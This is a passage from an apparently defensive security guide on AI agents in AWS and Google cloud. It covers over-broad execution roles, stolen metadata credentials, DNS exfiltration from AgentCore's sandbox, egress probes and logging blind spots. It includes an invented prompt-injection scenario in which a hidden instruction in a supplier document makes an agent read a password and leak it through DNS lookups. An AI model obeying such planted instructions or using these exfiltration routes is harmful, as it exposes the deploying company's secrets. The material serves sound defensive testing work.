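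By default, the service agent had no permission to read the organisation's mail, calendars or files, so the second condition was not met. The broad scopes would matter if an administrator later granted such permission, perhaps to let the agent read one shared folder. They leave permissions as the only limit on access to this data, whereas narrower scopes would still block Gmail and Calendar if the administrator granted too much.

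Google responded by documenting more clearly how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources, and it changed the development kit's deployment process. It also recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own. The company in the invoice example could create an account whose only permission is to read the invoice bucket. This fixes the storage problem, but only if the company makes the change and keeps the new account's permissions narrow. An account that can administer the whole project would be worse than the default.

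### What the metadata service adds

In both Zenity's research and the Vertex AI study, researchers obtained credentials from a metadata service. An agent's code needs credentials to call the cloud, so the provider can't simply switch the service off, but it can make accidental access harder.

In a companion study of AgentCore, Unit 42 found that the metadata service answered simple requests without requiring a session token. This is dangerous when an application has a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the application fetch an address of their choice. For example, the invoice agent might have a tool that fetches a document from a customer's link. If a customer supplies the metadata service's internal address and the tool doesn't check it, the tool could return the role's credentials instead.

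The session token requirement stops most tools that only fetch links, because a program must first get a token using a different type of request, then attach it to the request for credentials. Some flexible web-request tools may manage both steps. Unit 42 accepts that the missing token mainly saved an attacker some effort in a code interpreter, which is meant to run arbitrary code. BeyondTrust's researchers obtained credentials from AgentCore machines even when the token was required.

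Since AWS's change of 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents require session tokens. Agents deployed earlier may still accept requests without a token until the owner changes a setting. New tools also require tokens in accounts that had never used AgentCore's machines before the change. Otherwise, according to Unit 42, AgentCore's browser and code interpreter tools accept requests with or without a token by default, so a tester has to check these tools separately from the agent.

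Two flaws reported in September 2026 show that credentials can also leak through the software around an agent. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws in the AgentCore SDK, the library developers use to build on the platform, could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach its credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found that the name of a software package was enough to do this. An agent might easily take such a name from a user's request or a web page.

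The SDK flaws, unlike the default roles, are programming mistakes, so a customer with a carefully written policy can still be exposed. The policy then determines how much the attacker gains. Customers also have to find out which version of the SDK each agent uses.

### Are insecure defaults a vulnerability?

AWS disputes that AgentCorruption revealed a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that an AWS spokesperson said the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a good case about the metadata service, because it states openly that any code in the machine can obtain the role's credentials, and an agent that calls AWS could hardly work otherwise.

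AWS was also probably right about a smaller finding. Unit 42 discovered that the metadata service returned a web address for writing to a storage bucket in an internal AWS account. AWS replied that its own code uses the address to upload service logs. The address allowed writing to only one location, and Unit 42 noted that this limited the damage.

The defence of the broad roles is weaker. AWS did warn against using them in production, and in June 2026 it explained that its policies for the newer AgentCore CLI, a command-line tool, were broad to make prototyping faster. A developer testing an idea in an empty account loses little from such broad policies. AWS also points out in its current documentation that agents differ, so no single least-privilege policy for deployment fits every project.

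The starter toolkit created the memory store and the image repository itself, so it could have limited the role to those two, whatever the agent was for. It could also have left out the permission to call other agents, which a newly deployed agent doesn't need if it has no others to work with. AWS later narrowed the default role, which is further evidence that a tighter default was practical.

The practical risk depends on how many companies run production agents under default roles, which the experiments don't show because they took place in the researchers' own accounts. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* argues that organisations which missed the development-only warning are exposed in production, but Mitigant sells tests for this weakness. The best indirect evidence is Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study of serverless applications, in which 630 of 789 applications had resource wildcards.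 Those developers wrote their own policies. People who let a tool write the policy seem unlikely to check it more carefully, so I expect default roles to be fairly common in production.

The warning is also easy to miss, because it is in the documentation, while deployment creates the role automatically. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* guide for the starter toolkit presents automatic role creation as a feature, although developers can specify an existing role instead. AWS now directs toolkit users to the AgentCore CLI.

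The sample role in AWS's current documentation gives no access to other agents' memories, interpreters or runtimes, which makes it much safer than the role Unit 42 examined. But it still gives an agent access to every container image in the region and lets it list the names of log groups. In theory, an attacker who took over the invoice agent could still find the company's other agents and copy their source code.

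### Narrower identities

AWS explains on its security blog that customers can't use the runtime's settings to narrow an AgentCore execution role for each request. Instead, the agent's code can request a second set of temporary credentials with a session policy that restricts them further. For example, the invoice tool could request credentials that give access to only the current customer's folder.

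This limits the damage if an attacker gets the agent to request another customer's invoice, as long as the application supplies the customer's identity and the model can't change it. It offers much less protection if the attacker runs code on the same machine, because that code can get the original role's credentials from the metadata service and bypass the restriction. To prevent this, the company would have to run the invoice tool somewhere the attacker's code can't reach and keep the agent's own role from reading the files directly.

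Giving each agent a separate identity makes it easier to write a policy for that agent, but it doesn't make the policy narrow. The starter toolkit could create a role for a newly deployed agent, but wildcards in the role's policy still gave that agent access to the other agents.

### Checks on roles and trust policies

These experiments justify the following checks, most of which a tester can carry out by reading the account's configuration:

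1. Find the role behind every agent and tool, and establish who or what created it. AWS notes that AgentCore may attach a role automatically if an account uses a feature called role manager, so the owner may never have chosen one. Roles created before the end of September 2026 deserve particular attention.

2. Replace wildcards with named resources for agent memory, interpreters, images, runtimes and secrets. An agent usually needs its own image and memory, and only a few of the others. Developers should also keep passwords and keys out of container images, in case someone downloads one.

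3. List every tool and agent that a role may run, then add the permissions of the roles behind them. If the invoice agent can run code in the finance team's interpreter, the tester should treat payroll as within its reach.

4. Check who holds InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, including through a policy that allows all AgentCore actions. BeyondTrust recommends denying it across the organisation except to approved identities.

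5. Check who may pass a role to AgentCore, and which roles AgentCore may assume. Administrators should remove AgentCore from the trust policy of any role that no agent or tool needs.

6. Read the conditions in each trust policy. AWS's sample limits a role to AgentCore resources in one account and region, but lets any of those resources use it. AWS recommends naming the exact runtime where possible. This should also stop someone from attaching the role to a new tool.

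7. Remove the execution role from code interpreters and browsers that don't call AWS. These tools can run without one, in which case an attacker finds no role credentials there. Agent runtimes always need a role.

8. Require session tokens for the metadata service on agents deployed before 14 February 2026, and check interpreters and browsers separately.

9. Look for the permission GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId. It lets an agent obtain a token for a user by supplying an identifier, without proof from the login system. AWS's sample role includes this permission, but AWS advises customers to deny it where signed login tokens are always available.

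10. Compare the role with the people who can use the agent. AWS says an execution role should have no more privileges than its callers. A public chat agent can't meet this rule literally, because its users have no cloud permissions at all. A workable version is that no user should be able to get anything through the agent that the company wouldn't give them directly.

11. On Vertex AI, replace the default service agent with a dedicated service account, and check which buckets and Workspace files that account can open.

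Mitigant tests a role by placing two agents in one account, giving the first the role and treating the second as the victim. A defender can confirm the results in the same way, using a decoy agent with invented conversations as the victim and trying to reach its memory, image, interpreter and runtime from the first agent. IAM should deny every attempt that the first agent's work doesn't require. The tester should repeat the exercise after each change to a role and confirm that the agent can still do its normal work.

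## Tests of outbound network rules

Zenity's attack on an AgentCore agent depended on the agent being able to connect to the researchers' server. Egress control is meant to block such connections while allowing those the agent needs, which leaves an attacker with slower routes such as the chat window.

An ordinary web connection has several stages, and most egress controls act on only one or two of them. Suppose the invoice agent fetches a page from a supplier's site. Its machine first gets the site's numeric address from a resolver, a server that looks up names in the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address on a numbered port, usually 443 for encrypted web traffic. While setting up encryption, the machine normally sends the site's host name unencrypted, so that a server hosting several sites can select the right one. Everything after that is encrypted, including which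 page the agent requests and any data it sends.

On AWS, a customer can set rules for these stages in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside the customer's account.

### What each control can see

| Control | What it sees | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security group | Protocol, port and numeric address | Connections to addresses or ports it does not list | Names, content, and lookups through AWS's resolver |
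| DNS firewall | Names looked up through the VPC's resolver | Lookups of unapproved or known-bad names | Connections straight to a numeric address, and lookups through other resolvers |
| Network firewall | Addresses, ports and host names, plus content if it decrypts the traffic | Connections to unapproved hosts | Lookups through the VPC's resolver, and some false host names |
| Filtering proxy | Web requests, including their headers | Requests to unapproved hosts, or particular kinds of request | Traffic that does not go through the proxy |
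| Private endpoint with a policy | The AWS resource a request concerns, and which account owns it | Requests for other accounts' resources | Traffic that does not go through the endpoint |

A security group is a list of permitted connections attached to a machine. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new group allows all outbound traffic until somebody removes the default rule. A tightened group can still be very broad. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample deployment for coding agents, describes a group that allows port 443 to any address so that the agents can reach GitHub. The same rule also lets them reach an attacker's server that listens on port 443. AWS also lists traffic that security groups do not filter, including DNS lookups through its own resolver and requests to the metadata service for ordinary cloud machines, so even a group with no outbound rules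 does not block these.

AWS's DNS firewall checks each name before the VPC's resolver looks it up. The customer writes rules that allow a name, block it or raise an alert, and the firewall applies them in order of priority. According to AWS, the resolver blocks lookups by default if the firewall stops responding. The sample deployment instead lets them through unchecked, so that an outage does not interrupt agent sessions, which can last eight hours. This setting is sensible for an agent that writes code, but less so for one that can read payroll files.

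A DNS firewall does not stop a program that already knows the IP address it wants to reach. In the sample deployment, AWS accepts this gap for a "confused agent", which looks up names as ordinary programs do, but not for a sophisticated attacker. To guard against the attacker, it suggests adding a network firewall, which costs about $274 a month per firewall endpoint, compared with less than $1 a month for the DNS firewall's queries.

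The network firewall only partly closes that gap. The firewall in AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) reads the host name in each connection and drops the connection if the name is not approved. But the machine making the connection supplies the host name, and AWS warns that traffic could bypass the filter if someone manipulates the name. A filtering proxy, which AWS (2025) released as a preview, is meant to protect against false host names and can also filter on the headers of a web request. A firewall or proxy has to decrypt traffic to examine encrypted content, so the agent's machine must trust the firewall's or proxy's certificate.

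The network firewall and the DNS firewall cover different DNS lookups. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that lookups through the VPC's resolver never pass through the network firewall. If a program sends its lookups to another resolver, they bypass the DNS firewall, and only the network firewall can refuse them.

Configuration mistakes and bugs can also let traffic past a filter. When several VPCs share one AWS network firewall, its domain rules apply by default only to traffic from the firewall's own VPC, until the customer adds the other VPCs' address ranges. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The flaw, which a tester would have missed by only reading the configuration, let data leave for unapproved destinations despite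 the customer's allowlist.

### A stranger's bucket behind an approved name

The invoice agent reads its files from S3, so its allowlist has to include S3. The easy way is to approve every name under amazonaws.com, as AWS does in its example allowlist for agents. AWS warns in the same post that this also allows access to public S3 buckets and other addresses that AWS hosts for its customers. Anyone can open an AWS account and create a bucket. A DNS firewall or network firewall with this rule would allow an attacker's bucket as well as the company's invoice bucket, because both names are under the approved domain.

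A narrow execution role helps, because IAM will refuse a write to the attacker's bucket if the role doesn't permit it. But the role limits only requests made with its own credentials. An attacker who runs code on the agent's machine could avoid those limits by using credentials from their own account.

An endpoint policy closes this gap. A VPC endpoint is a private connection between the customer's network and an AWS service, and the policy attached to it decides which requests may pass. The policy that AWS gives for S3 amounts to this:

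> Deny: every S3 action.
> On: any bucket.
> If: the bucket belongs to an account outside our organisation.

An organisation here is the group of AWS accounts that a company manages together. The rule applies to every identity and depends on who owns the bucket, so the attacker's request fails whichever credentials it uses.

The company can't use this policy unchanged, though. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains that AgentCore periodically refreshes an agent's container image, and that AWS keeps the pieces of the image in an S3 bucket. AWS owns that bucket, so the organisation-only policy would probably block the refresh. AWS's sample endpoint policy for AgentCore allows only reads from the image bucket. The tightest policy for the invoice agent would allow only reads from the image bucket and the invoice bucket.

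The policy also applies only to requests that go through the endpoint. If the VPC also has a general route to the internet, a request for a bucket in another region may take that route. AWS therefore advises customers who want tighter control to use endpoints for AWS services and to put only the necessary external domains on the firewall's allowlist. The DNS firewall still has to allow the AWS domain names, because the agent's machine needs them to find the endpoint.

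Any approved site where strangers can have accounts poses the same problem as S3. AWS's sample deployment approves a GitHub domain that serves users' own files, and AWS notes that data could leave that way. An AWS endpoint policy can't restrict traffic to GitHub, but the owner can approve fewer domain names, use a proxy that distinguishes between kinds of request, or accept the risk.

### Blocklists and allowlists

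A customer can block known bad domains and allow the rest, or allow only the domains the agent needs. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* presents both as legitimate uses of the product.

Blocklists are easy to adopt. AWS's *Managed Domain Lists* describes free lists of domains associated with malware, the control of infected computers, and other threats. AWS updates them automatically, using its own data and data from the security company Recorded Future. Customers can't read the lists, which makes them harder for attackers to evade but also prevents customers from checking whether a particular domain is included. AWS recommends running a list in alert mode before enforcing it, since it may block something the customer needs.

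A domain gets onto a blocklist only after somebody has connected it with an attack, so one newly registered for a single target won't be on any list. Security companies have tried to address this by treating new domains as suspicious. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall now supports Palo Alto Networks* (2026) announced a preview in which customers can block newly registered domains as a category. This should catch attackers who use a domain soon after registering it, but an attacker can avoid the block by waiting. AWS also sells an advanced tier of its DNS firewall that looks for lookups that resemble data exfiltration, whichever domain they go to.

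An allowlist blocks an attacker's new domain even if nobody has seen the attacker before, because the domain isn't on the list. But the owner has to find out which domains the agent needs. In its sample deployment, AWS suggests logging lookups for one to two weeks of real use, adding the missing domains, and only then blocking the rest. The sample's starting list covers the main package sources for Python and JavaScript, but AWS notes that agents working in Go or Rust may need more. Any job that didn't run during those two weeks may fail later, as can happen when a role's permissions are trimmed based on usage logs. If an attacker was already active during the logging period and nobody reviews the entries, the attacker's domain could also end up on the list.

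Websites add a further complication because their pages often load parts from other domains. In an example from AWS, an agent with permission to visit the AWS documentation site may see broken pages unless the owner also approves two other domains, one of which is cloudfront.net. That domain belongs to AWS's content delivery service, and any AWS customer can publish material under it. Approving all of it would therefore admit strangers' servers, much as approving all of amazonaws.com would. It is safer to approve the exact host that the page uses, or to accept a page that looks bad but is still readable.

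Allowlists and blocklists both need constant manual updates that leave gaps, according to AWS's *Simplifying policy management with URL and Domain Category filtering*. AWS offers a feature that can do some of this work by analysing web traffic and drafting firewall rules from it.

Agents in one VPC also tend to share a list of allowed domains. In AWS's sample, each code project can specify extra domains, but the DNS firewall merges them and applies the combined list to every agent session in the VPC. If the invoice agent shares a VPC with a research agent that browses widely, the invoice agent can look up every domain the research agent can. Putting the two agents in separate VPCs would prevent this.

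For an agent that can read sensitive data and needs few outside sites, the allowlist is clearly better. The invoice agent may need no outside sites at all, so its list would take little work to maintain. A research agent that has to open unfamiliar pages can't work under a strict allowlist, so it has to rely on blocklists and monitoring. Its owner should keep sensitive data and powerful roles away from it.

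### A sandbox that still resolved outside names

AgentCore's code interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives it access to the whole internet, VPC mode connects it to the customer's network, and sandbox mode is for customers who want isolation without building a network. AWS originally described sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

On 1 September 2025, BeyondTrust's researchers told AWS that this description was wrong. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), they had run a web request inside the sandbox to their own server. The request failed, as it should have, but the DNS lookup that preceded it had already reached their server.

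A DNS lookup can carry data in the name being looked up. When a machine looks up a name under a domain, the resolver passes the query to that domain's nameserver. Whoever runs the nameserver can read the whole name, including anything a program in the sandbox wrote into it, and can send information back in the answer. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, and BeyondTrust supplied one in October. Its researchers controlled the interpreter interactively using only DNS lookups, and used the interpreter's execution role to read invented customer records, keys and financial figures from a test bucket.

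The attacker first had to get code running in the interpreter, and could then take only what the interpreter's role could read. The role may have been a weak limit in practice. Unit 42 points out that customers who trust the sandbox often attach a more powerful role than they would give to an interpreter with internet access.

AWS deployed a fix on 1 November 2025. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one. Unit 42, which had found the same behaviour independently, reported it to AWS the same day. On 23 December AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of fixing the behaviour, although it rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Unit 42 published its own on 7 April in *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026).

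In its public statement, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode gives access to S3, and programs need DNS to find S3. AWS recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

On 15 April 2026, 226 days after the first report and 30 days after the public disclosure, AWS closed the channel after all. The sandbox now resolves AWS's own names and refuses outside names, but it still connects to S3. This weakens AWS's earlier argument because it shows that S3 never needed the outside lookups. However, the withdrawn fix suggests that making the change safely was harder than it looks from outside.

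Press coverage from before the fix is now misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes an expert who urged administrators to move critical workloads from sandbox mode to VPC mode immediately. That move could now leave customers less secure if they set up VPC mode carelessly.

### VPC mode and its resolver

Gebala, an independent cloud engineer, tested all three modes on 26 April 2026, eleven days after the fix, and published the results as Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*. The test ran the same code in each mode, in Gebala's own account in AWS's Frankfurt region:

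| Mode | Outside names | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Resolved | Anywhere |
| Sandbox | Refused | S3 only |
| VPC with no internet route | Resolved | Private endpoints only |
| The same VPC with a DNS allowlist | Refused | Private endpoints only |

The VPC had no internet gateway, which connects a VPC to the internet, and no NAT gateway, which lets machines with private addresses make outbound connections. A web connection to an outside site timed out, but the interpreter could look up the site's address because every VPC comes with an AWS-run resolver that can reach the internet even when the customer's machines can't. After Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only names under amazonaws.com, the outside lookup failed and the connection to AgentCore's endpoint still worked.

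Gebala did not run a nameserver to confirm that a lookup from the VPC reached the outside. The test used google.com, and a resolver may answer for such a popular name from its cache without querying an outside server. However, AWS describes this route in its guidance on data theft, so there is little reason to doubt it. Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, found the same thing on 3 December 2026 in a VPC with no internet gateway, NAT gateway or public address. Both a container workload and its host machine could resolve an outside name until a DNS firewall blocked the lookup. The behaviour is therefore a general feature of VPCs and is not specific to AgentCore.

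According to BeyondTrust's dates, AWS tightened sandbox mode eight days after Unit 42 published, so both Unit 42's and Gebala's results can be correct. This explanation is simpler than Gebala's guesses, which were that AWS had made the change before Unit 42 published or that Unit 42 had really been describing public mode.

AWS's documentation gives customers an incomplete picture. *Resource management* now says sandbox mode has limited external access and names S3 as the service it can reach. Unit 42 quoted an earlier version that also mentioned DNS resolution. AWS has since removed that wording, which fits the April change. The AgentCore guide to VPC mode says that a connected agent or tool has no internet access by default and can communicate only with resources in the same VPC. It recommends narrow security groups, private endpoints and traffic logs, but does not mention the DNS firewall.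 A customer who follows the guide exactly could therefore still have the open resolver that Gebala found.

AWS's automated check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* could add to the false confidence. It marks a code interpreter as non-compliant if it uses public or sandbox mode, but passes one in VPC mode whether or not the VPC has a DNS firewall. According to Gebala's results, a customer who switches from sandbox to VPC mode to satisfy the check, and changes nothing else, moves from a network that blocks outside DNS lookups to one that allows them.

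Other AWS publications do give the right advice. *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* states that security groups and network firewalls do not apply to lookups through AWS's resolver. *Prevent data exfiltration* lists the DNS firewall among the first things a customer should switch on, and explicitly applies this advice to AI agents.

VPC mode with a DNS allowlist and an endpoint policy is the stronger choice because the customer controls every rule. Gebala notes that in sandbox mode an attacker could in theory send data to their own S3 bucket if the interpreter's role had permission to write there, but did not try it. The sandbox runs in AWS's network, so the customer has no VPC endpoint there to attach a policy to.

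Testers should also check that they have found every interpreter. According to Gebala, AWS's ready-made interpreter does not appear when a script lists the account's interpreters. The compliance check likewise covers only custom ones.

### Six harmless probes

A tester can test all these rules without attack tools or real data. The following probes need a domain and a server that the tester owns, a nameserver for that domain, and a second AWS account outside the company's organisation. The expected results assume that the company has set up a DNS allowlist, a network firewall and an endpoint policy.

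| Probe | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Open a site that the agent needs | The page loads | The rules break the agent's work, or the probe itself is faulty |
| Look up the provider's published test domain | The DNS firewall refuses it | The blocklist is off, or an earlier rule allowed the name |
| Request a page from a new domain that the tester owns | No page arrives | An attacker's new server would be reachable too |
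| Request a page from the tester's server by its numeric address | No page arrives | The network depends on name lookups for its protection |
| Look up a fresh name under the tester's domain, without connecting | Nothing reaches the tester's nameserver | Data can leave in lookups, even with no internet route |
| Write an invented file to a bucket in the second account | AWS refuses the request | A stranger's account on an approved service can receive data |

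The tester should run the set of probes once from the agent's runtime, once from its code interpreter and once from its browser, because each has its own network setting. New network firewall rules take a few minutes to apply, so a probe that runs too soon may test the old ones.

AWS publishes harmless domain names for testing its blocklists. They resolve to 1.2.3.4 if nothing blocks them. These names are under amazonaws.com, so an allowlist that admits all of that domain may let them through before the firewall checks the blocklist. The test would then fail, even though the firewall might still block a real attacker's domain. Putting the blocklist rule ahead of the allow rule prevents this false failure. A pass shows only that the blocklist is working, not that it contains any particular attacker's domain.

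A request to a new domain will normally succeed under a blocklist alone, and the owner should see that result before deciding that a blocklist is enough. The tester has to request an actual page, because AWS's network firewall must let a connection open before it can read the host name. A probe that checks only whether the connection opened will report a gap that isn't there. On approved sites, a tester can mistake a refusal by the site for a block by the firewall. AWS notes that an "access forbidden" reply usually comes from the site's own defences against bots, and that a real block leaves an entry in the firewall's log.

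Trying to connect to a numeric IP address shows whether the network also inspects connections or filters only names. The connection is likely to get through, failing the test, if the company relies on a DNS firewall and a security group open on port 443, as in AWS's sample deployment. The company then has to decide whether it is defending against a confused agent or a capable attacker.

The only reliable evidence of whether a DNS lookup got out is the record at the tester's nameserver. A web connection can fail even when the lookup gets through. BeyondTrust saw a request fail inside the sandbox while the lookup arrived at its server, and in Gebala's VPC the connection timed out although the name had resolved. An error from the lookup itself is also ambiguous. Gebala's DNS firewall was set to answer that the name did not exist, and a genuine nameserver can give the same answer after receiving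 the query. Each attempt needs a name that nobody has looked up before, because the resolver may otherwise answer from its cache and send nothing to the nameserver.

When the agent tries to write to a bucket in another account, either the endpoint policy or IAM can refuse the request. If the agent's role has no permission to write to that account, IAM will refuse even if the endpoint policy would allow it. The tester should therefore use an identity from the second account that has permission to write to the bucket, and first confirm that it can do so from a computer outside the VPC. A refusal from inside the VPC then points to the network controls. Reading an invoice through the same endpoint confirms that the policy hasn't blocked the agent's real work.

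### How many lookups a theft takes

Lookups are a slow way to move data. DNS limits each part of a name to 63 characters and the whole name to roughly 250, so 100 bytes of stolen data per lookup is a reasonable round figure. The number of lookups is then:

> lookups = size of the data in bytes / 100

| What the attacker takes | Size | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| One set of temporary credentials | 1 kB | 10 |
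| One invoice as a PDF | 200 kB | 2,000 |
| A spreadsheet of customers | 1 MB | 10,000 |
| An archive of payroll files | 1 GB | 10,000,000 |

Even a crude alarm is quite effective against bulk theft. Suppose the defenders set one to go off when an agent makes more than 1,000 lookups an hour to a single unfamiliar domain. An attacker who tries to take the spreadsheet at full speed will trigger it a tenth of the way through. One who stays just under the limit can move about 100 kB an hour, so the spreadsheet takes ten hours and the payroll archive takes about 14 months.

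Stealing the credentials takes only ten lookups, or 1% of the alarm's hourly limit. An agent's machine may make that many while starting a session, so a threshold low enough to catch the theft would cause many false alarms. The attacker may not need any more lookups, because they can then use the credentials to download the payroll archive from another computer at normal speed.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, has an alert for cloud machines that send data out through DNS. For something as small as a key, though, defenders would do better to watch for domains the agent has never queried before. This requires DNS query logs, which the customer has to switch on. A DNS allowlist is better still, because it blocks even the first of the ten lookups.

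The company can also make stolen credentials less useful. AWS describes policy conditions that accept requests only from an expected network. If the payroll bucket refuses requests from outside the company's VPC, an attacker who holds the role's credentials has to go back through the agent to read the bucket. The payroll archive then has to leave by the slow route, where the volume alarm has a good chance of detecting it.

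## What cloud logs record of an attack on an agent

Most of the detailed logs of an agent's work on AWS, like the DNS query log, are off by default. A company can run an agent for months believing that AWS is logging the agent's actions, then find after an attack that it recorded only a few of them.

### Log sources and their defaults

These are the main sources for an agent on AWS:

| Source | What it records | On by default? | What it cannot show |
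|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log, management events | Who called a service, which action, when and from which address. Includes secret reads and most model calls | Yes, for the last 90 days | Prompts, answers, or why the agent acted |
| Audit log, data events | Work on the data itself, such as opening a stored file or invoking an agent | No, and AWS charges extra | What the file or the request contained |
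| Model invocation log | Full prompts and answers, with the model and the role | No | What a tool did after the model asked for it |
| Network flow log | Numeric addresses, ports and traffic volume | No | Content, and lookups through AWS's resolver |
| DNS query log | Each name looked up, by which machine, and the answer | No | Connections straight to a numeric address |
| Agent trace | The order of model and tool calls in a session | Summary metrics only | Anything the agent's code does not report |
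| Content-filter log | What a filter detected in a prompt or answer, and whether it blocked it | No | Attacks the filter does not recognise |
| Billing | The cost of each service | Yes | Individual actions, or a cheap attack |

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that management events are operations on the account's resources, while data events are operations on or in a resource and are often too numerous to log by default. Sending a prompt to a model through the usual Bedrock endpoint is a management event, while searching a company's document store is a data event. The distinction is not intuitive, because reading a password from AWS's secrets store is a management event but reading a payroll file from S3 is a data event. With default settings, CloudTrail therefore records an attacker reading the password but not the payroll file.

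Model calls can also be missing from the default logs. Bedrock has a newer address, bedrock-mantle, which accepts requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming libraries. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, model calls made there are data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default, and alert rules that look for Bedrock's usual event source will miss them. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that the model invocation log is also off by default and does not currently capture calls through bedrock-mantle. A developer who moves an agent to the newer address can therefore remove its model calls from both logs without seeing an error. The company can restore the CloudTrail records by switching on data events, but it has to record the prompts in its own code.

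Customers also have to create network flow logs themselves. AWS's *Flow log limitations* says these logs omit lookups sent to AWS's own DNS server and traffic to and from the instance metadata service. An attacker can therefore fetch a role's credentials and send them out in DNS lookups without either step appearing in the flow log. The log does include traffic to a DNS server that the company runs itself.

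The DNS query log covers the first of those gaps, but the customer has to connect it to each VPC, or to a profile that several VPCs share, according to AWS's *Managing Resolver query logging configurations*. The log doesn't cover a code interpreter in sandbox mode, which runs outside the customer's VPC. AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025) states that the log also omits repeat lookups that the resolver can answer from its cache. This hardly affects the detection of data theft, because each lookup that carries new data uses a new name, but a defender can't use the log to determine how often an agent returned to the same address.

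AgentCore provides metrics for the agent itself by default, such as figures on sessions. AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* says that developers must change an account setting once and add a library to the agent's code to get the full trace. AgentCore creates a log group for each agent runtime but provides no logs by default for the code interpreter and the browser, the two tools that give an attacker the most freedom.

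The content-filter log comes from Bedrock's guardrails, which check prompts and answers for prohibited material. AWS's sample record shows one filter blocking violent content and another blocking an email address. If several guardrails check the same text, the record doesn't identify which of them made which finding. A bill gives even less detail. Nuth (2026) argues in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* that some organisations notice stolen model access on the bill before they see it in a security log. Nuth works for Tenable, which sells monitoring, but the claim is plausible for thefts that run up large charges. A bill is unlikely to reveal the theft of one password, because it adds almost nothing to the total.

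Google and Azure have similar logs with different defaults. Google's audit logs always include administrative changes, but for most services they include data access, such as reading a secret, only if the customer switches this on. Azure's activity log covers changes to resources, but Azure logs reads from Key Vault, its secrets store, only after the customer adds a diagnostic setting. AWS therefore records secret reads by default, while Google and Azure do not. On both Google and Azure, the customer must also switch on logs of prompts, DNS lookups and network traffic.

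### An invented attack, line by line

Suppose a supplier sends the invoice company a document with a hidden instruction telling the agent to fetch the password for the accounting system and then look up a name under the attacker's domain. The agent's role can read that password, although the agent doesn't need it for its work. The agent runs in a VPC without a DNS allowlist, and the model follows the instruction. In the table, "(off)" marks a line that appears only if the company has switched on its log source.

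| Time | Step | Audit log | Other logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:01 | The application passes on a customer's question | The application's role called the agent (off) | Agent trace: a session began (off) |
| 10:02:02 | A tool reads the supplier's document from S3 | The tool's role read this file (off) | Agent trace: a tool call (off) |
| 10:02:03 | The agent's code sends the document to the model | The agent's role called this model | Invocation log: the prompt, with the hidden instruction (off) |
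| 10:02:06 | The agent's code reads the accounting password | The agent's role read this secret | Agent trace: a tool call (off) |
| 10:02:07 | The agent's code returns the password to the model | The agent's role called this model | Invocation log: the prompt, now with the password (off) |
| 10:02:09 | The agent's machine looks up the attacker's name | Nothing | DNS query log: the name, the machine and the answer (off) |

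With default settings, the company's logs contain two calls to the agent's usual model and one read of a secret, the accounting password. These entries look normal unless the reader knows that this agent has no use for that password. The company can tell that someone read it, but not why or whether it left the network.

The invocation log contains the hidden instruction. The DNS query log contains the outside domain name, including the stolen password if the attacker put it in the name. AWS's *Values that appear in VPC Resolver query logs* lists the other fields, including the response code and any DNS firewall rule that blocked the lookup or raised an alert. The flow log would not record the lookup, but it would record a connection if the machine then connected to the address it received.

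A content filter might add a line to the log at 10:02:03 if it classified the instruction as an attack. A filter that checks only for violence or email addresses probably wouldn't, because a request to fetch a password contains neither.

An investigator also has to put the log entries in chronological order. AWS warns that entries in CloudTrail's files do not appear in any particular order, so the retrieval of a secret may appear before the model call that led to it.

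### Tracing an action back to its cause

Even with every log source enabled, the audit log entry for reading the secret identifies only the agent's role. It doesn't include the customer whose question started the session or the supplier's document. AWS would record much the same entry if a developer had asked the agent for the password during a test.

A defender could try to match the lines by time, but busy agents make this unreliable. If the invoice agent handles 600 conversations an hour and each lasts four minutes, then about 40 are open at any moment:

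> open conversations = 600 per hour × 4 minutes / 60 = 40

The secret read at 10:02:06 could belong to any of them.

A defender can reliably match two records only if they share an identifier. For a model call, the audit log and the invocation log both contain the request identifier, so the defender can join their entries. Reading the secret is a separate request, and its identifier isn't in the invocation log. The defender can connect that request to a conversation only if the agent's trace stores the session identifier and the request identifier that AWS returned for every tool call. The defender can then follow the secret read to the tool call, the session, and finally the customer and the prompt.

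AgentCore supports the first half of this. The application can send session and trace identifiers with each request, and AWS's tracing library passes them on. The invocation log also has an optional field for labels, where the agent's code can put the session identifier.

A company can link actions to conversations in the audit log itself if the agent's code requests narrower credentials for each customer. AWS includes a session name in the identity it logs, and the requester sets that name. If the code uses the conversation's identifier as the name, the log entry for reading the secret will contain that identifier.

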